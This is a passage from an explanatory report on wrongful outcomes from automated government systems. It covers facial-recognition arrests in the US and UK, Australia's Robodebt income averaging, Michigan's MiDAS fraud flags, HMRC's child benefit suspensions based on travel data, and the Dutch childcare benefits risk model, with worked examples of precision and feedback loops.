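The restaurant manager then picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew the man as a regular customer. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. A licence plate search found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. That is weak evidence by itself, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. But Dillon lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular customer, which should have made the officer doubt the match.

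The warrant application, filed more than six months later, included the 93% score and the manager's choice. The lawsuit alleges that the application left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the fact that the suspect was a regular. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, 59 days after the arrest, and a court process later wiped the arrest from his record.

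Jacksonville Beach police responded that prosecutors decide whether to proceed with a warrant. The sheriff whose office ran the search said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause. The sheriff's office that operates FACES said it was wrong to arrest someone solely because his picture appeared in a face search.

### How a lineup repeats the software's error

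In an ordinary lineup, police might suspect a man because he owned the getaway car. If he is innocent, there is no reason for him to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence. A face search removes this protection because it selects people for their resemblance to the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, and these will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does, so a witness with a good memory may choose the candidate even if he is innocent.

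A rough calculation shows how much weaker a lineup identification is when an innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit. Suppose a witness who sees the real culprit in a lineup picks him 70% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect with no special resemblance 10% of the time. If police began with a 50% chance of having the right man, a pick raises the probability to about 88%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the same pick raises it only to about 54%. These percentages are invented, but the difference does not depend on the witness being careless or dishonest.

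Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police who put a lookalike found by facial recognition in a lineup may in effect "trick" the witness. The ACLU says that in more than half of the 15 cases it had counted by July 2026, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, police treated an officer's comparison of the pictures as confirmation. Having a detective, or a language model that can read images, compare the same two photographs again does not usefully corroborate the match, because the comparison relies on the same resemblance that produced it.

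Police can make a weak lineup even less reliable by prompting the witness. In St Louis, two men beat a security guard on a train platform and left him with a brain injury. He told detectives he remembered almost nothing. The detectives ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man wearing a hood and a surgical mask, and picked Christopher Gatlin from the results. Eight months after the attack, the guard looked through six photographs, put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him, suggesting he picture the men in a stocking cap, until he chose Gatlin.

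This identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. The judge threw out the identification after watching a police recording of it, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 2024. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said he did not consider these steps a reliable way to identify a suspect.

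### The known cases

In January 2025, the Post counted eight wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 that June in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The newest addition was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had held for nearly three months over a car theft. The ACLU's published lists do not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky led to an important ruling in November. Adding him brings the total to 16 as of early December 2026.

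The total depends on what counts as a false match. The Post included Jason Vernau, a Miami businessman who spent three days in jail over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque on the same day. Including him would bring the total to seventeen. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville arrest but calls the man only "Nick". He may be Richardson, so listing them separately could count one man twice.

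These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most American police departments do not have to report their searches. The Post found that only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose them. If a defendant pleads guilty without learning about the search, the case will probably never be counted. One supplier, Clearview AI, told potential investors that 3,100 departments used its tools, so the known cases probably come from a very large number of searches.

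Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. Federal tests in 2019 had found that some algorithms misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men. A higher false match rate could partly explain why most of the people in the count were Black, but so could more frequent arrests of Black people, which put more of their photographs in mugshot databases.

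### Britain and the live camera figures

British police have the same problem with searches of stored photographs. Thames Valley Police matched a picture of a burglar in Milton Keynes to Alvi Choudhury of Southampton, about 100 miles away, and asked Hampshire police to arrest him. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury had no convictions. His photograph, more than four years old, was in the Police National Database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Police held him for almost ten hours. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the burglar in the picture.

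Choudhury is suing, and Gould's account gives Choudhury's side of the dispute. In that account, one wrongful arrest put his photograph in the database, which made the next one possible. Dillon's lawyers fear the same could happen to him because they believe his pictures are still searchable.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested the database's search tool. Gould reports that in results published in December 2025, the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. In such tests, a false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold, so the 5.3% is not the chance that a particular match to an Asian man is wrong. The figures show that Choudhury belonged to a group at greater risk, but they cannot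 show that bias in the software caused his arrest.

For live facial recognition, police park a van with cameras on a busy street, and software compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the number of faces scanned, so we can calculate rates that remain unknown for American searches. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced roughly 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted ten as false. That is a false positive rate of about three per million faces and a precision of about 99.5%. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people.

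The false positive rate of London's cameras is close to the four per million of the early American terrorist watchlist, where more than two in five of the referred matches were wrong. The share of wrong matches differs mainly because the base rates differ. London's cameras produced about 650 correct alerts per million faces, while the American system produced about five per million checks.

London's system also has a threshold, so it can return no match, and its watchlists contain thousands of faces rather than millions. An officer can compare the person in the street with the picture and ask for identification before making an arrest, while a detective with an old surveillance image has only photographs to compare until someone finds the suspect. The London figures are limited because the force itself decides which alerts were false and because, like the American watchlist counts, they cover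 only mistaken identities.

### Bad police work and "lead only" policies

Defenders of the technology argue that police, not software, make wrongful arrests. The trade publication Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* made this argument in response to the Post's investigation. It said the software worked as intended by finding people who looked like the suspect, and the police failed to check alibis or obvious physical differences. Several cases fit that account. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. In New Jersey, DNA and fingerprints from the scene did not match Nijeer Parks.

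A face search can also be useful as part of a careful investigation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition alongside phone location records, social media posts and other evidence, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

But police departments have known for years that a match is not enough. The St Louis police policy described results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from basing any decision on them alone. Jacksonville Beach's policy treated them as "strictly investigative leads". Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a face search could not by itself establish probable cause.

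The Post's review suggests that such policies often fail. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had sought corroboration. Fifteen of the remaining 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

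In the cases reviewed, 15 of the 23 departments (65%) had made arrests without corroborating the facial recognition match, but this is not the share of arrests made that way. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also be more careful than others, or their uncorroborated arrests may be easier to find. Not everyone arrested this way was innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor said that officers must be free to use common sense in identifying suspects.

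The cases since then have followed the same pattern. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticised officers there for treating candidate matches as probable cause. Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing over the six months she spent in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a face match. She alleges that they had no corroborating evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

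Police mistakes are part of the cause, but blaming the police doesn't provide a remedy. The software reliably produces convincing lookalikes, and a policy that merely calls them leads doesn't specify what an officer should do next. Jacksonville Beach's policy required officers to make their own "identity determination". Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a lineup met that requirement, even though the face search had determined whose picture went into it.

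### Detroit, Indiana and the Kentucky ruling

Under Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, police can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a lineup. They must first find independent evidence. Indiana has a similar state law. These rules are stricter than an ordinary "lead only" policy because a lineup can repeat the software's mistake. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition altogether.

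Elsewhere, the limits depend largely on judges. In August 2025, a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had sought her arrest warrant. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, and the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reported that the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would clear her. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief in the case that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reported that Woodruff had spent ten hours in jail. Her lawyer said they would appeal.

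Osorio's lawsuit has fared better so far. A Florence detective had him arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw "good reason" to think that a warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained more fully how Osorio was identified.

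Meredith did not decide whether the detective had relied on the match alone. That is a question for later in the case, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The detective denies wrongdoing. For now, Meredith also denied him qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The decision does not bind judges in other districts.

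Meredith also did not settle how much corroboration police need. A detective who arrests someone on a face match alone now risks a lawsuit in Meredith's court, while the Detroit officer won after a witness had picked the same person from a lineup. An officer can still gain legal protection from a lineup that adds almost no evidence, except in places with rules like Detroit's.

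## Robodebt and debts inferred from averaged income

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt, the Australian government used software to compare tax records with benefit records and billed welfare recipients who could not explain a difference between the two. It left the people it accused to find the evidence, whereas Detroit police must now look for independent evidence themselves before they seek an arrest warrant based on a face match. The government identified the right people but mislabelled many of them, telling recipients who had reported their earnings truthfully that they had under-reported them and owed money.

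### From a year's pay to a fortnight's debt

Australians on unemployment, student and parenting benefits report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, which was then part of the Department of Human Services. By law, each fortnight's benefit depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of money. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, and they need to give only one total for the tax year, which runs from July to June.

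A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department turned annual totals into debts. Software compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person for an explanation. If the person did not reply, gave details that the department did not accept, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the department treated the difference as an overpayment and demanded it back.

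Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, earning nothing and truthfully reporting nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight:

| | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to Centrelink | None required | A$0 |
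| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings, although all 13 of her reports were truthful. The debt would be smaller than that, because a benefit falls by only part of what a person earns. If each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight cut her benefit by 50 cents (an invented rule), she would appear to owe A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The department's 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

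Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, got a debt this way. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her wages over all twelve months.

Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Suppose a man on benefits all year conceals A$1,500 from a single fortnight's work, and his employer reports it as income for the whole year. The average is A$58 a fortnight, so under the same invented rule he would owe nothing.

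The method gives the right answer only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a full tax year. The share was around 5% for the main unemployment and student benefits, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings, and more than 80% at some point earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

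Robodebt's averaging rule was a single division that a clerk could do on paper, and it used no machine learning. More accurate tax records would not have helped, because even a correct annual total does not show which fortnights a person worked.

### How a discrepancy became a debt

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The discrepancy prompted a review that used new evidence. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, require the employer to say what it had paid and when.

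Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, about 14 times as many as staff would have handled at the old rate. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department stopped collecting the evidence itself. Recipients had to disprove the employer's figure or owe the debt.

Many people who received Robodebt letters could not prove what they had earned. The department was asking about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The online system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because it failed to match two versions of the employer's name. Officials left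 the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Other recipients never knew there was anything to disprove. The department wrote to postal addresses and online accounts that former claimants had often stopped using. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that the full scheme would average most people's income by default. People who did log in could also have their income averaged. If they confirmed the annual total because it was correct, the software then spread it across the year without warning them.

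By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation. The department took repayments out of current benefits and tax refunds, and some people first heard of their debt from a private debt collector.

A face recognition system with a threshold can return no match, but Robodebt had no equivalent for a fortnight in which the department did not know what someone had earned. The software used the person's average income instead, and the department treated a missing reply as consent. The department then added a 10% penalty, which by law required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether such proof existed.

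### How many people and how much money

Published totals for Robodebt range from about 380,000 to 866,857, mainly because they count different things. The largest is the number of discrepancies the department initially planned to review, and one person could have several.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the first settlement of a class action against the government, gives the clearest count of people. The class had about 648,000 members. About 433,000 had debts based on averaged income, and about 381,000 of those had repaid some or all of the money. Another 13,000 had paid more than they turned out to owe. The department had calculated the remaining 202,000 members' debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied.

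Two other figures fall between 433,000 and 648,000. The government statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese) refers to more than 500,000 victims, and Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives 526,000. Neither source explains its count. Both counts may include people whose averaged debts the department later recalculated from better evidence.

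The court put the debts based on averaged income at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. The Royal Commission's figures are less than 1% lower, with A$1.751 billion written off, of which A$746 million was refunded.

None of these figures gives the scheme's precision. The averaged debts were unlawful because the government had no proper basis for them, but some of the 433,000 people had been overpaid, and nobody has established how many. Whiteford's data suggest that the averaged amount was usually wrong even for those who had been overpaid.

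The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister read out the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had instead had a net cost of about A$565 million. That estimate predates the second compensation settlement.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Officials knew about the legal problem before Robodebt began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing and told them to develop the proposal.

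By 3 March, the draft for Cabinet no longer contained the warning. It did not mention averaging and stated falsely that the method of assessing income would stay the same. It also said that no new legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March. Ministers who relied on the document had no way of knowing that the measure raised a legal question.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and public complaints followed. By Christmas the news was full of people with plainly wrong debts. The media also reported the suicide of a young man. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it but kept averaging. Beach (2026),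 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a chance to expose the problem that year. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman's office a legal opinion written after the investigation had begun. It allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law in support. When investigators pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and claimed that the plan had since changed to let people correct the tax figures, though the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and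 officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Tribunal decisions challenged the method more directly. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and throughout 2016 and 2017 its members cancelled debts because an average did not prove what anyone had earned. One decision, on 8 March 2017, explicitly found the method unlawful, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. The department complied with the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, so no higher authority ruled on the method. First-level tribunal decisions were also unpublished, so a recipient with the same kind of debt was unlikely to learn that someone else had won.

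In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the government could not use averaged tax data to decide someone's entitlement. Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. The Department of Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme, but it never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

Two Federal Court cases finally forced a change. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt, and government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule. (The US government similarly took a plaintiff off the No Fly List and argued that his lawsuit was over.) The department also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September that averages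 could not prove a debt without other evidence of steady earnings. With Amato's case also before the court, the government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. It settled with Amato soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The class action began on the day of that announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim. The government then promised to refund or cancel every debt based on averaged income.

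Most of the earlier corrections had applied to one person's debt, while the rule that produced the debts stayed in use. People with the knowledge and confidence to appeal were the most likely to have their debts cancelled, and each cancellation removed someone who might have forced a general ruling. The departments also decided which legal advice outsiders saw. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these gaps. It called for agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions and give people a clear way to have those decisions reviewed. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and a procedure for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions.

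### The officials' defence

For years before Robodebt, the department had matched tax data and occasionally averaged incomes, and ministers and officials argued that the scheme merely continued this practice. But the Royal Commission found that staff had previously averaged incomes only in limited circumstances, usually when the recipient agreed and other information suggested that the result would be reliable. Robodebt used averaging by default, without the recipient's agreement.

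Officials also described averaged income as the best available evidence when someone had failed to respond. An agency needs some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, or anyone could keep an overpayment by not replying. But a failure to reply does not show when a person worked, and the department could have obtained better evidence, because it had legal powers to get pay records from employers and had used them in its manual reviews.

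The government's other justification was its duty to recover public money. Some people really had been overpaid, and the Royal Commission objected to asking them, years later, to repay money they had already spent. It also doubted that much was left to collect. Staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each of those years and had probably recovered most of the money. Many of the remaining overpayments may have been too small to cover the cost of recovering them.

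Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had said averaging was an established practice when recipients did not respond. The commission rejected this evidence as untrue. It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the proposal still relied on averaging and did not ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared.

### Compensation and corruption findings

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. The judge called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

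The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the settlement in 2024, and the next year the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, without admitting liability. Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He considered the case that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared, to be stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, though it was never tested at trial.

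A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. People who repaid a debt based wholly on averaged income can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants who choose an individual assessment may receive more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

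The company that helped fund the case had planned to seek A$71.25 million from the compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Beach allowed it A$35 million, and in August it went to the appeals court (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual claims are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026).

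The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a separate federal watchdog, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. It opened an inquiry after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy who had no conflict ran the inquiry.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting of the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt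 inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

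## Fraud flags in Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain

Two years before Robodebt began, Michigan started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide which unemployed people had committed fraud. MiDAS issued these findings from October 2013 until August 2015, often without human review. In Britain and the Netherlands, officials made the final decisions, but they too stopped payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them.

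### Michigan's automatic findings

People claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan had to report any pay week by week. MiDAS compared their reports with employers' figures and could treat a mismatch as fraud. In many cases the agency spread the quarterly pay an employer reported evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. People could therefore seem to have hidden earnings in weeks when they had earned nothing.

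An employer's accurate weekly figures could also lead to a false accusation. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a woman named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to fill in her weekly reports, but the employer had given the state the actual amount for each week. Her figures added up to the right total, yet the computer classified her reports as fraudulent. She took a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

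Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes state records that point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, the $47 million system. As a result, people were often accused on the basis of incomplete information.

The 93% in that headline comes from a state review, and Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the counts. The computer flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, so precision in the reviewed cases was about 6.5%. The review covered 42% of the flagged cases, and precision among the rest could have been different.

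The agency then turned to 28,000 cases that staff had helped the computer decide (Associated Press, 2017). By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Staff may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, but the two batches may also have contained different kinds of case.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages across its weeks, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. As with Robodebt, some of the people it cleared may therefore have been overpaid.

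WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that by August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. None of the people in these cases had appealed, so about 44,000 unsupported fraud findings had stood despite the right to appeal.

In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action alleging that it had seized people's property without due process. Of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system had wrongly accused, about 3,000 were plaintiffs (University of Michigan, 2024). The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022).

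### Britain's missing return journeys

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had good reason to look for parents who had emigrated. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, nearly all of whom must live in the UK, and after the first claim it may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's attempt to find those who had left, in which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared claimants with airline passenger records and picked out people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

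In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced HMRC staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that the flagged people were still working in Britain, and dropped 12% of the flags. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people before asking them anything, and later decided that 61% of them were not entitled to the money. A flag that survived the payroll check therefore raised the chance of finding an ineligible claimant from about one in 90 (roughly 2,200 of the original 200,000) to about six in ten.

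HMRC began using the method on a large scale in August 2025 and moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office search also went back five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

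The payroll check had partly covered gaps in the travel data. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the point of departure. The data also left out ferries and trains, so a parent who flew to France and came home by sea seemed never to have returned. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from home but fly back to the Republic of Ireland and cross the border by road. HMRC investigated 826 Northern Irish claimants, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible.

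Across the UK, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before it stopped opening new cases at the end of October. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament that by 27 July 2026 it had found about 14,400 of them eligible and 9,300 ineligible. Precision was therefore about 39%, and three in five suspensions were wrong. (Reports from January 2026, such as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, give a higher number of reinstatements, which HMRC later corrected.)

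Neither total is exact. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply and counted them as ineligible. Not replying is some evidence of emigration, since a family still living at the address has good reason to call when the money stops. But letters get lost, and some people find forms too daunting to complete. Parents going to most European countries had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC also later let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some people who had left.

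HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. Human review did little to protect the 14,400, because staff no longer compared the travel record with the payroll record before suspending payments. After HMRC reintroduced a simplified payroll check, it automatically restarted 5,327 payments by mid-November, using evidence it had held all along.

HMRC estimates that the exercise saved about £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records first and given parents a month to respond before it stops any payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed under the new rules involved ineligible claimants.

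### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A parent could disprove the factual claim behind HMRC's travel flag, but a high risk score gave a Dutch parent no such claim to answer. The Dutch state pays part of a family's childcare costs in advance, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for the poorest, and settles the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" in 2013. If an application scored high enough, the authority suspended payments and a civil servant investigated.

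The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality and gave higher scores to people without it. According to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, the model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number. This carried information about nationality, because an adult with a new number has probably arrived from abroad recently.

The civil servant investigating an application knew that the model had selected it but could not see why, and so could not tell whether the model had responded to a suspicious claim or to the applicant's foreign nationality. Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster over even a minor error. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs, was enough for the authority to demand back all the benefit it had paid. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

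Other rules made the label more damaging. If a parent with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, officials automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they tended to owe more. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its anti-fraud work, which rewarded accusations whether or not they were true.

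Families lost their homes, and some parents' marriages broke down. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. Amnesty International says 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. Harsh recovery rules did much of the harm, and Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, so neither figure is a count of the model's errors.

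According to a letter from the Dutch government, the country's data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unnecessary, discriminatory and improper. In December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice to the families was unprecedented, and the government resigned in January 2021.

According to figures from Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the model would select someone of foreign descent were 8.4 times the odds for other recipients in 2014 and 5.7 times in 2018. These ratios don't measure how many of the suspicions were wrong.

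### How investigations feed the next selection

Part of the Dutch model was "self-learning", meaning that it adjusted its own scoring over time. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the system as a "discriminatory loop". In such a loop, officials investigate only the people the model flags, and the results train the model to choose whom to flag next, so the agency does not learn whether the people it did not flag broke the rules.

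Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 10,000 claimants, and exactly 5% of each group cheats. An agency can investigate 1,000 people a year. Out of habit it starts with 600 from A and 400 from B, picking people at random within each group. It finds 30 cheats in A and 20 in B. Seeing more fraud in A, it moves 100 investigations there the next year, and does the same every year after that:

| Year | Investigations in A | Investigations in B | Cheats found in A | Cheats found in B |
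|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth year the agency finds fraud only in A, although 500 people in B are cheating. An analyst could have spotted the mistake in the first year by calculating the share of investigated people who were found cheating, which was 5% in both groups. This works only because investigators chose people at random within each group. If they had picked the most suspicious-looking people in each, the two percentages would depend on how they picked. And if reviewers sometimes call innocent people fraudsters, as Dutch reviewers did over missing signatures, the group that gets more reviews will also get more false fraud labels.

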